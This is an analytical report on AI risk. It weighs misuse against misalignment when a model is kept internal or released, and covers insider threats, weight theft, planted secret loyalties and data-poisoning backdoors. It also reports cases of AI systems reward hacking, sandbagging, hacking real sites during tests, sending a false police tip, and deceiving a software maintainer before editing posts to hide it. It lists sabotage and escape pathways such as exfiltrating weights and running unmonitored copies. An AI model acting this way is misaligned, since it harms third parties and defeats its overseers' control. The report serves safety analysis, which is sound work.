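The two companies disagreed about what this meant. According to Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic aprovechando fallos* (2026), Cathedral wrote in its draft report that ordinary business software could compromise even the most advanced organisations, which it called a wake-up call for every American company. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that it had no evidence of anyone else using the same flaws.

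*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), cites an Anthropic spokesperson who said Cathedral spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the purchased tools. That suggests Anthropic had protected its own systems considerably better than its suppliers had protected their software. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report and thought the researchers had found a significant problem common to companies that connect outside applications to their systems. He said Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Anthropic's own policy lists central control of third-party applications among the likely precautions against opportunistic theft of weights.

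Cathedral read staff messages about unreleased models without a state's budget or a year of work, and a more patient attacker could use such messages to find out who has access to what. Cathedral did not show that a thief could have moved from the sales systems to the weights.

On 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a conference room, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors charged the engineer with intercepting conversations, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The criminal complaint alleges that the engineer was not authorized to enter the room but was recorded near it by security cameras about half a dozen times in September, and that a camera OpenAI installed after the discovery showed the engineer checking behind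 the television. It doesn't give a purpose for the recordings. OpenAI dismissed the engineer and said it had "no indications" of improper access to weights, source code or customer data.

If the allegation is true, an employee was willing to spy on the company, though by recording conversations and not by misusing a model. In an earlier case of alleged theft, the US Justice Department announced charges in March 2024 against a Google engineer for moving confidential AI files to a personal account while secretly working with companies in China. Prosecutors described those files as trade secrets, not as model weights.

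In April, people whom Anthropic had not approved gained access to its restricted model Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026), citing a Bloomberg story, reported that a handful of users in a private Discord chat got in on the day Anthropic announced the model, partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor. They guessed the model's web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Two weeks later they were still using it regularly, though reportedly not for hacking, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic opened an investigation and said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

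Anthropic's partners already had Mythos Preview, so it was not strictly an unreleased model. The group also didn't need the weights, so Anthropic could close the route they had used, which it could not have done if they had stolen a copy. But Anthropic had restricted the model specifically because of what people might do with it, the restriction failed on the first day, and it was luck that the group had no interest in hacking.

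### Tampering with training

Anyone who can change a model's training data, what its training rewards, or the code that runs the training can change how the model behaves. Delaney and colleagues list the places where a malicious employee might interfere: the artificial training data, the simulated tasks a model practises on, the data meant to make it behave well, the tests, the training code, and the AI systems that grade its answers. A misaligned model with the same access could interfere in the same places.

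*AI-Enabled Coups* uses the term "secret loyalty" for one possible result. A secretly loyal model works normally for everyone, including the people testing it, but advances the interests of a hidden person or group when it has the chance. The paper's example is military robots that pass their security tests and carry out a coup after the army has deployed them. A less dramatic case might be a coding model that writes good software for the whole company but occasionally leaves a weakness that only one person knows how to use.

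This begins as misuse, because a person has deliberately used an AI model for a harmful end. The model then acts on an aim that the company and the users did not intend, which is misalignment. Staff who caught the model falsifying a safety test might be unable to tell whether someone had planted the aim or it had arisen by accident in training.

The label matters if it determines the response. A company that treated secret loyalty as misuse, and followed the rule of thumb, would hold back release but keep using the model internally. But the person who planted the loyalty may want the model used for exactly that internal work. If the model helps train its successor, the loyalty could pass to the next model without further action by that person. Dismissing an employee who misuses a model ends their access, but a loyalty they had planted would remain.

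If a chief executive orders the loyalty and a few engineers carry it out, one could say that the developer intended the model's behaviour and that the model is perfectly aligned with the person in charge. The model would still deceive its users, most of the staff and perhaps the board. Whether this counts as misalignment depends on whether "the developer" means the organisation or whoever controls it.

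A reviewer who checks each batch of training data separately might not notice someone doing this, because the effect may come from the combination of batches. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026), Clarke and colleagues studied small models and found that poisoned data with little effect by itself can create a hidden backdoor (a behaviour that appears only under particular conditions) once someone adds clean, contrasting data. The finding does not show that one employee could give a large model a lasting and complicated loyalty, which is much harder than creating a simple backdoor.

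Most of the defences work by making changes to training visible. Anthropic plans to have AI search its development logs for training data and processes that conflict with its published account of how its models should behave, which should also help. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report what share of the changes to their training systems a human expert reviews. As AI takes over more of the reviewing, companies also have to consider whether they can trust the reviewer, because a secretly loyal model searching the logs could leave out evidence against whoever it is loyal to.

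### A worked example

To see how these risks add up, suppose, using invented figures, that a company never releases a model but gives 500 staff access to an unrestricted version. Each of them has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it in any year. There is also a 2% chance each year that somebody steals the weights, and anyone who steals them misuses them.

The chance that a given employee does not misuse the model in a year is 0.9999. If the employees act independently, the chance that none of the 500 does is 0.9999^500, or about 0.951. The chance that nobody steals the weights is 0.98. Multiplying the two gives 0.932, the chance of a year with no misuse of either kind. That leaves a chance of about 6.8% that someone misuses a model with no outside users.

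| Change to the invented case | Yearly chance of misuse by staff | Yearly chance of theft | Yearly chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 2% | 6.8% |
| The company cuts access from 500 people to 50 | 0.5% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Vetting or logging halves each person's chance of misuse | 2.5% | 2% | 4.4% |
| Dangerous uses need the approval of a second person | 0.1% | 2% | 2.1% |
| Better security halves the chance of theft | 4.9% | 1% | 5.8% |
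| The company stops internal use but keeps the weights | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| The company deletes the weights | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The table omits halting release because the company has already done so. Of the measures with a large benefit, cutting the number of people with access sacrifices the least, since few of the 500 are likely to need a version without refusals. Delaney and colleagues ask companies to report how many people can query a model, how many can retrain it and how many can access its weights, including the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. They also ask how many can use versions with weaker filters.

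The figure for a second person's approval is optimistic because it assumes that misuse requires two malicious people among the 500, that they don't influence each other, and that nobody can trick an honest colleague into approving. A real conspirator would try to recruit or deceive a colleague. Vetting keeps out some people with harmful aims, while logging deters others and catches some of them early, but the two measures have the same effect in a calculation this simple.

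The risk also grows with time. The original figures give a chance of about 0.8% over six weeks, about as long as Anthropic used Mythos Preview before announcing it, and about 30% over five years. A short delay before release therefore adds little to the danger from insiders and thieves, but continuing to use a model without ever releasing it adds a good deal.

The result depends heavily on the 1 in 10,000 figure, which nobody has measured. If each employee's chance were 1 in a million, the yearly total would be about 2%, nearly all of it from theft. If it were 1 in 1,000, the total would be about 41%. The calculation also ignores tampering, treats every misuse as equally bad, and assumes a junior tester is as likely to do harm as the head of research. It can't be used to estimate how much danger a company faces, but it shows which measures can reduce the danger and that withholding release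 does not.

### Are insiders too few to matter?

One reply is that a few hundred employees pose little risk compared with millions of customers. A company vets its employees, knows their real names and can monitor the systems on which they use the model. Employees also risk their careers if they misuse it. Google and Anthropic have put off stronger measures against insiders for similar reasons.

The reply is often right as a comparison of a released model's two groups of users, but that depends on how good the public safeguards are. If, to use invented figures again, a company releases the same model to 10 million people and 1 in 100,000 of them tries to do serious harm with it in a year, there will be 100 attempts. If the safeguards fail against 1 attempt in 100, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, far above the 7% from insiders and thieves. If they fail against 1 in 1,000,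 it is about 10%, and the two dangers are similar in size. If they fail against 1 in 10,000, it is about 1%, and most of the remaining danger comes from inside the company and from theft. As a company gets better at stopping its customers from misusing a model, its own staff and thieves account for a larger share of the danger.

The comparison is irrelevant for a model that stays inside the company. Customers can't misuse a model they can't use, so the company only has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the model could help to kill millions of people, a risk of a few per cent a year might be too high.

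The claim that insiders are few and vetted also fails to account for contractors, who may not go through the same checks as employees. One of the people who got into Mythos Preview worked for a contractor. Delaney and colleagues warn that even excellent vetting can't remove the risk from foreign agents, who are difficult to catch. Some insiders can also do things that no customer can. They may be able to retrain the model, copy its weights or alter its successor, so counting insiders understates what one of them could do.

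Outsiders cannot easily judge how closely companies watch their staff. Two cases support the reply. OpenAI traced the recorder to a specific employee, who by the company's account had planted it a few days earlier, and Anthropic's monitoring caught part of what Cathedral was doing. But Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Although those systems watch AI and not people, a company that plans to use AI to look for malicious staff will depend on similar tools.

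Much of the evidence that could settle the question is not public, and some of it probably shouldn't be. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies give regulators the details of their defences against insiders in a confidential annex, because publishing those details would help the insiders the defences are meant to stop. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies disclose at least roughly how many employees can use internal models and how senior they are. Outsiders could then start to replace the invented figure of 500 with a real one.

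The reply is weakest for the people in charge. Vetting, logging and a second person's approval depend on somebody else in the company being able to say no, and a chief executive may be able to dismiss that person or switch off the log. For this reason, Anthropic's recommended controls on insiders extend to its own chief executive, but only once models can automate research. Giving fewer people access, which cut the number in the worked example by more than half, does not restrain an executive who still has access.

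## Does wide release make a misaligned model more dangerous?

The rule of thumb depends on release adding little to what a misaligned model can do. If it adds a lot, withholding the model protects people from misalignment as well as from misuse.

Delaney and colleagues divide the risk from a misbehaving model into means, motive and opportunity. Release doesn't change the weights, so the model's abilities and tendencies stay much the same. It mainly changes opportunity, which depends on the model's affordances, a concept from *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2024), by Lee Sharkey and colleagues. Affordances include a network connection, a password and an hour without supervision, but not skill at hacking, which is an ability the model has wherever it runs.

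Stix and colleagues use that paper's definition of an AI system, which includes a model's weights and also the prompts and databases around it, since those strongly affect what the model can do. A public chatbot and an internal research assistant can therefore be different systems, with different risks, even when they run on the same weights.

### What release adds

Most obviously, a widely released model performs many more tasks. A fault that appears once in 10 million tasks has about a 1% chance of showing up in a test of 100,000, so a developer could easily release the model without having seen it. With millions of users, some would then find it by accident. Users would also put the model in situations that no tester had thought of, and misalignment may appear only in certain contexts. In its *Risk Report* of February 2026, Anthropic thought it plausible that Claude Opus 4.6, then its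 most capable model, would occasionally attempt serious sabotage in unusual contexts that threw it off its normal helpful behaviour.

Customers also connect a model to their own email, code, machines and money. The developer chooses what the model can reach inside the company, but after a wide release thousands of other people make that choice for their own systems, and most of them know less about the model's faults than the developer does.

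Anthropic expected major governments and technology companies, including some other frontier AI developers, to make substantial use of Opus 4.6. A misaligned model could sabotage research at a rival developer much as it could at Anthropic. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing ones, but customer privacy limits enforcement. A model that selects and summarises information for government officials could steer their decisions. Anthropic believed that governments accounted for a large majority of the sabotage risk from use outside AI developers.

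A misaligned model doesn't need special access to influence the public. Suppose 100 million people ask it for advice on some question, and a slight slant in its answers changes the minds of 1 in 1,000. It would have changed 100,000 people's minds, although no single conversation would look wrong. A model used only by a few thousand employees could not have that effect.

The developer also sees less of what a released model does. In February, Anthropic's automatic monitors for misaligned behaviour did not cover external deployments, though OpenAI has since monitored a released model for misalignment.

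### One flaw in every copy

Copies of a model share their weights, so they also share their flaws. Suppose 1,000 organisations each have a 1% chance of a grave failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten will fail, and the chance that all 1,000 do is 1 in 10^2000. If the organisations all rely on one model, and the failure comes from a flaw that the same conditions would trigger in every copy, there is a 99% chance that none fails and a 1% chance that they all do. The average is ten failures in both cases, but if all 1,000 fail together, no working organisations are left to help repair the damage.

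Shared flaws have an advantage if copies of the model fail one at a time, because the first failure reveals the flaw in the rest, and a developer that hosts the model can correct all the copies at once. This helps much less if a single event triggers every copy on the same day, or if customers have downloaded the weights.

Copies might also pick up bad behaviour from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents (models that use tools to work through a task). Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected the wrong answer, so no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade any attempt to get around the tests and told the agent to report a task it couldn't complete. Agents that cheated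 wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented this. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated.

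Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw its six neighbours' code from the previous round, but not whether it had been accepted. One planted agent always cheated and 64 others always submitted honest work. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the planted honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share that cheated was 12% after three rounds.

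The gap between 44% and 2% may overstate the influence of neighbours, because Vaid did not randomly assign cheating neighbours to agents. Agents may have been more likely to cheat on some problems than on others. The team experiments are stronger causal evidence because they changed only what the agents saw in the record.

Cheating carried over to new problems only in some conditions. When agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat broke the rule, compared with 32% of those that had not. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes (39% against 32%). When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites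 other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

Fudging a faulty programming test is far from severe harm, and the experiments do not show that agents would copy sabotage or theft. They do show that a model's behaviour when tested alone can be a poor guide to its behaviour among other agents. Spreading also depends on agents seeing each other's work. Copies of a model serving a million customers in separate conversations have little chance to do this, while agents writing code in one company's shared repository do it constantly. The study is therefore a reason to worry about connected copies, and the most closely connected copies may be the ones the developer runs internally.

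### What a model can reach inside the company

Internal use may be more dangerous than wide release because internal systems can have more access. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists things a company might let an internal system do but would never allow a customer's system to do: read private code, change experimental code, start training runs, and work with other internal AI systems. A public chatbot can't change the developer's production systems. Companies can also keep retraining internal systems and changing what they connect to, with no release date to prompt new tests, so earlier safety results may no longer apply.

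The internal model may also be more capable. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a model called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Anthropic's Mythos 5 and is intended only for internal use. If such a model were misaligned, it would have both greater ability and better access than any model on the market.

Internal models often have fewer restrictions too, but the least restricted model in a company may not be the one with the most access. Helpful-only versions have the fewest restrictions, and Anthropic says it does not generally use them in Claude Code, its programming tool, or give them opportunities for sabotage comparable to those of its main models.

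In February, Anthropic set out eight pathways by which a misaligned model could help lead to a catastrophe, six of which involve Anthropic itself. The table gives the company's view of what each pathway would require of Opus 4.6 and how much protection monitoring and similar safeguards offered.

| Pathway | Where | Misaligned acts required | Protection from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose, a little at a time | Anthropic | Many, simple | Weak |
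| Sabotaging a few important safety experiments | Anthropic | Few, complex | Moderate |
| Hiding weaknesses in code for later models to use | Anthropic | Few, complex | Moderate |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Anthropic | Some, moderately complex | Moderate |
| Copying weights to an outside server and operating there | Anthropic | Few, complex | Moderate |
| Running an unmonitored copy on the company's own machines | Anthropic | Some, complex | Weak |
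| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Outside | Varies | Moderate |
| Steering decisions in major governments | Outside | Many, moderately complex | Weak |

Anthropic gave four reasons for concentrating on its own use of the model. Its models are likely to receive many of their most powerful affordances inside the company first, and self-preservation and similar goals are most likely to come up there. Internal use also gives models the easiest access to large amounts of computing power, and sabotage there could do the most to change the later course of AI development.

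That last reason complicates the comparison with release. A model that corrupts its successor's training data does so inside the company, but much of the harm may come when the successor is released to millions of users. Kwon and Casper make the general point that internal deployment is upstream of external deployment. Withholding the first model from release would not prevent the corruption, though withholding the successor would limit how far it spread.

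Anthropic's ratings are a company's judgments of its own products. In February it rated the overall risk from sabotage "very low but not negligible", largely because it had found no sign of lasting dangerous goals in Opus 4.6 and doubted that the model could carry out a complicated plan unnoticed. In August it raised the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Outside checks on the August assessment were limited. METR's review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was by its own description relatively lightweight and based solely on the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

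Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (August 2026) compares internal and external use for two kinds of misalignment: misalignment that the company knows about and misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from external use "unlikely compared with internal usage". But it thinks such harm is only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, compared with "likely" for internal use.

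Anthropic's confidence about internal use depends on monitoring that has gaps. Mowshowitz notes that the August report discloses an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. In February, Anthropic had said its reasoning might no longer hold if a model worked in such a high-risk setting while fewer than 25 technical staff could see what it was doing.

### Tests that reached real websites

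A model that only its developer uses can still act on the outside world if it has an internet connection. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes what Claude models had done on real websites. The models had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

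Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip through a police website about unsolved murders in Philadelphia while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, but the page contained no description. The tip went to spam and the police never investigated it, but they criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

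Haiku 4.5 was already a public product, so in this case only the setting was internal. Anthropic reports that all the incidents of these kinds it has found had minimal real-world effects. The false tip was partly due to a gap in the instructions, and nothing about it suggests a plan. It is weak evidence about sabotage or any other severe harm, but good evidence that keeping a model's work inside a company does not keep its effects there. Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

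Anthropic considers those actions much less severe than four others, which it examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). During hacking exercises, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. As is standard in such tests, the models were running without the safeguards against hacking that released versions have.

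Anthropic calls the behaviour misaligned but narrow. The models kept to the exercise, worked alone, did not try to hide their actions and sometimes tried to stop. The company thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. But when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even as it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. So a mistaken belief that everything was simulated does not fully explain the behaviour.

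Something similar happened when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5, also with the safeguards off. The institute gave the model a hacking challenge on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

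These incidents support the case that internal settings can be more dangerous, since the models had fewer restrictions than a customer's version would. They also suggest a remedy that a company can add without stopping development or release. Anthropic has built a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and suspicious) that recognises when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

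### A billion outside tasks against a million internal ones

Suppose a model commits one harmful act in every 10 million tasks, wherever it runs. Suppose also that the public gives it a billion tasks a day, and the company's staff and systems give it a million. It would commit 100 harmful acts a day outside the company and one every ten days inside.

If every act were equally bad, release would account for 99.9% of the harm. But an internal act might corrupt a safety test, while a typical outside act might damage a spreadsheet. If a typical outside act does one unit of harm and each internal act does 1,000, each setting produces 100 units a day.

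| Change to the invented case | Outside harm per day | Internal harm per day | Share of harm that withholding release prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Internal use grows to 10 million tasks a day | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Harmful acts are ten times as common in internal tasks | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Monitoring stops 90% of harmful internal acts | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| One outside task in 1,000 is as sensitive as internal work | 200 | 100 | 67% |

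Automating AI research would increase the number of internal tasks and probably the damage each harmful act could do, which weakens the case for relying on limits to release. Good internal monitoring strengthens that case, because most of the remaining harm comes from outside the company. The last row of the table represents release to governments, banks or other AI developers. If one outside task in 1,000 is sensitive, there are as many sensitive tasks outside the company as inside it. A developer could prevent that extra harm by restricting those uses while keeping the model on general sale.

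The example's least realistic assumption is that the rate is the same everywhere. Anthropic found three of its four hacking incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, or one incident per 47,000 transcripts. When it widened the search to 481 million transcripts of many kinds, it found only the same four, or one per 120 million. The UK institute's figure for Mythos 5 was about one run in five. These figures measure different things and come from different models, so they don't give a general rate, but they do show that the task and setting can change the rate enormously.

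Total harm is also a limited measure when the concern is catastrophe. A thousand spoiled spreadsheets might do as much harm as one sabotaged safety test, but only the sabotaged test could lead to the loss of control over a later model. A company worried about severe harm should count only the outside acts that could contribute to it, which excludes most of the 100. That favours the view that internal use is more dangerous, except where customers have given the model similarly important access.

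Outside use also exposes faults. Kwon and Casper note that released systems attract user reports, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors, while internal systems produce no such signals. In the invented case, if people notice and report 1 harmful act in 100, the public will produce a report every day and staff will produce one every 1,000 days, or almost three years. If the company's monitors catch half of the harmful acts inside, they will catch one every 20 days. Early release is therefore most useful for finding faults when a company monitors its own models badly.

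Wide release makes a model safer inside the company that developed it only if public use exposes the faults that matter there. Customers will quickly discover that a model invents facts or deletes files without asking, and correcting those habits may make it safer everywhere. But a model might misbehave only when it has a chance to change a training run. Customers can't give it that chance, so even a billion public tasks a day would not reveal the problem.

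## Which capabilities serve both misuse and misalignment?

The rule of thumb also works only if each dangerous capability belongs to one category, so that a company can tell from a test result whether to hold back release or stop development. Several of the capabilities that worry companies most belong to both categories, and hacking is the clearest example.

### One flaw, two attackers

Suppose a model can find an unknown flaw in a common remote log-in program and write code that exploits it. A criminal asks for that code and uses it to break into a hospital, lock the patient records and demand a ransom. Or suppose an engineer at the AI company asks the same model to finish a long data job overnight. The job needs files that are protected by the same log-in program and that the model has no permission to open, so the model uses the flaw to get in. The code could be identical in both cases,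 and a test of whether the model can write it would give the same score.

The company could catch these cases at different points. Refusals and filters can catch the criminal's request because the request is itself a warning sign. The engineer's request is harmless, and the only signs of trouble are in what the model does next. A model that always kept to its instructions would never have opened the files, but it would still help attack the hospital if it followed a criminal's instructions just as faithfully.

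In September 2026, OpenAI said it had to guard against both malicious users of its model Astra and unauthorised actions by the model itself. It added that the model's own actions are a danger during internal development as well as after release. In its May governance framework, OpenAI had in effect counted skill with software flaws twice. The hacking tiers cover finding and exploiting flaws, and the loss-of-control tiers include the example of a model that can plant flaws in code and hide them well enough to survive expert review.

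Misuse has the longer record outside the laboratory. Criminals were already using AI in real attacks before RAND ran the trial described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The best evidence of models hacking without being asked comes from tests that went wrong. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that in one incident, a research model could not reach the fictional target of its exercise, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a real company's application. At one point in the test, it recognised that it was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, and stopped. Testers had told this model to hack something, so the case is weaker evidence about the engineer's overnight job, where nobody mentioned hacking.

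### Why hacking weakens other safeguards

Most of a developer's safeguards are software that records what a model does, keeps it off the internet, checks its outputs and controls access to the weights. A model that gets better at hacking may also get better at defeating this software, while getting better at designing pathogens does not have that effect. OpenAI gave this risk as its reason for requiring misalignment safeguards at its High level for hacking. At the Critical level, OpenAI names its own infrastructure as a possible target, alongside military and industrial systems.

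Suppose a company has three safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in 1,000. But if all three run on one computer system, and the model has a 1 in 20 chance of breaking into that system, the chance that all three fail is about 5%, or about 50 times as high. A fourth safeguard on the same system would barely help.

A criminal who used the model to break into its developer could do the same damage and also steal the weights. Better security therefore protects against both dangers. Google says that measures against theft also make it harder for a model to copy itself out of the company.

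Defenders can use hacking skill too. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. Google cites automated defence as one reason it doesn't recommend costlier protection for the weights of models that are good at hacking. But defenders gain only if they find and fix flaws before someone exploits them, and a hospital may take months to install a patch that a software company wrote in a day.

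### Automated research, manipulation and biology

Other capabilities also have two pathways to harm, though the pathways are less alike. The table lists the main safeguards for each.

| Capability | What a person could do with it | What a model could do unasked | Safeguards against both | Mainly against misuse | Mainly against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Attack hospitals, banks or utilities | Get past restrictions and monitoring | Secure weights, isolated systems, prompt repair of flaws | Refusals, request filters, identity checks | Training to respect limits, monitoring of the model's actions |
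| AI research | Build stronger models after stealing this one | Sabotage safety research or the training of later models | Secure weights, logs, review of changes to training | Vetting of staff | Limits on what the model can change, independent repetition of its safety results |
| Manipulation | Run scams and influence campaigns | Deceive the people overseeing it | Independent checks on what the model or its user claims | Tracing and closing networks of fake accounts | Evidence about the model's conduct that does not come from the model |
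| Biology | Make a weapon | Make a weapon, or get people to make one | Secure weights, screening of orders for genetic material, preparation for pandemics | Refusals, request filters, identity checks | Keeping the model away from laboratory equipment |

Google warns that unrestricted access to a model that can fully automate AI research could let people "(or AI systems)" with enough computing power quickly reach much more powerful capabilities. It also gives a reason to worry less about theft at the lower of its two research thresholds, where it expects the speed-up to come from models working within a company's larger systems. A thief who copied only the weights would not have those systems.

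The evidence for misalignment in research is better than the evidence for misuse, though it mostly concerns minor or simulated harm. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that frontier models had sabotaged code in simulated deployments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it tested for cheating in hacking evaluations sometimes broke the rules or went outside the task (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). A model that cheats at a hacking exercise might also cheat at a safety experiment, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. No comparable public evidence shows a thief using a stolen model to speed up AI research.

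Automated research can also weaken human control without theft or misalignment. If a company's models improve its AI systems faster than its staff can test them, the staff may approve systems they do not understand. Google calls such dangers structural, and says that research ability raises the risk from misuse, misalignment and structural causes. A company that had to classify this capability under only one of these causes would leave out part of the danger.

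Google classifies manipulation only as misuse and sets a threshold for models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. An AI company's own safety review is such a setting, and a model could try to persuade the reviewers that a failed test was an equipment fault. OpenAI similarly defines harmful manipulation mainly in terms of influence campaigns and election interference, although it considers deception by the model under loss of control. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing before it. That makes sense for influence campaigns, which leave traces across many accounts, but monitoring comes too late if the model has already deceived the people who decide on release.

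Scammers and propagandists have used AI for years, so misuse has far more known cases than misalignment. The strongest evidence of a model deceiving people unasked dates from July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the hacking exercise in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted against real people. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When somebody challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

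Nobody had asked the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI had never before seen a model aim such deception at real people. But the agent was trying to finish the exercise, its instructions did not forbid this approach, and AISI could not be sure when the agent understood that the people were real. It was trying to deceive strangers to get the answer, which is quite different from deceiving its overseers to keep its freedom. The agent also tried to plant instructions for other people's AI coding tools to follow. Had that worked, one model would have been misusing another, a case that does not fit neatly under either misuse or misalignment.

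Biology comes closest to fitting one category, misuse. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. In laboratory work, AISI's internal studies found that novices with AI could succeed at hard tasks, but in a randomised trial, mid-2025 models did not substantially increase the number of novices who completed complex procedures. All of these findings concern people using models, and no known incident involves a model pursuing a biological weapon for its own ends.

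A hostile model would also need a way to do physical laboratory work. It could control the equipment itself or get people to do the work by paying, persuading or deceiving them, so its skill in biology would be of little use without some skill in manipulation or hacking. A company that tested each capability separately could miss that combination. For now, though, nearly all the evidence supports treating biology as a misuse problem, and the most relevant safeguards are those that keep the wrong people from getting help.

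### What a capability test leaves out

A capability test measures what a model can do, usually under conditions that bring out its best performance. Propensity is what the model tends to do when it has a choice, and intent is what the user wants to do with it. Two models with the same hacking score can therefore pose different risks. A model that helps anybody who asks but never exceeds its instructions is dangerous if the public can use it. Another might refuse every criminal but break restrictions that slow it down, which makes it dangerous when its own developer uses it.

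A company also cannot infer a model's propensity from its capability. AISI found no clear trend between models' ability and their attempts to cheat, and concluded that training methods had a large effect. Anthropic traced its models' break-ins to recklessness in pursuit of a task and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models disregarded or misread evidence that the internet was real. Different training might reduce both tendencies while leaving the model just as good at hacking. However, even if the rate of cheating stays constant, each attempt can do more damage as the model's ability grows.

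Propensity is harder to test because it depends on the situation and because a model's own account of its behavior is unreliable. When asked about their cheating, models in AISI's study described it as wrong less than half the time. Different tests can also give conflicting results. Astra never attacked off-limits systems in OpenAI's trap tests, but AISI found that in simulations Astra made unsanctioned attacks through other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

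A model's tendencies can distort its capability score if it sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms on a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag undetected when researchers pushed it to. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the company has some reason to think the model wasn't sandbagging.

Misuse depends on the model's tendency to refuse as well as the user's intent. In a February 2026 report quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had sometimes knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons while operating a computer in tests. Such harm involves both a person with a harmful aim and a model with poor judgment. An earlier sabotage report (Anthropic, 2025) excluded threats in which deliberate harm by humans plays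 a central part. This exclusion keeps such a report manageable, but someone else then has to assess the cases where a malicious user and a careless model make each other worse.

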